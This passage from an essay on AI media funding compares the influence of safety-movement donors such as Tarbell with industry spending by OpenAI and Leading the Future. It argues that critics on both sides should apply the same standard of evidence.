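Industry funding makes some of the critics look inconsistent. Anyone who distrusts a reporter because Tarbell pays their salary has more reason to distrust a talk show that reports to OpenAI's head of communications. OpenAI complained to NBC about a Tarbell fellow months before it bought that show. But critics who apply a standard selectively may still be right about the cases they raise.

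It is harder to say which side has more money for persuasion. Leading the Future's $125 million is nearly five times Tarbell's recorded income, but much of it pays for election campaigns. Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion for the safety movement is at least eight times Leading the Future's, but it includes a lot of research funding. Both totals therefore overstate media spending. A closer comparison would be between the Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign and Build American AI's spending on similar work, but Build American AI's full budget isn't public.

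Industry money also does not cancel out the influence of safety donors. If Tarbell's choice of fellows tilts an outlet's AI coverage, industry funding for a chatbot for another newspaper's archives does not correct it. Emily Bender, who regards predictions of AI doom and AI abundance as the same hype, might even say that the two kinds of funding push coverage in the same direction.

The same standard of evidence should apply to both sides. Johnston's first article relied on a client list and a few social media posts, evidence much like the personal connections that critics cite against Tarbell. The case became much stronger only when Leading the Future acknowledged that a vendor had used the site. One reader who praised the investigation also asked Johnston to disclose his own funding sources.
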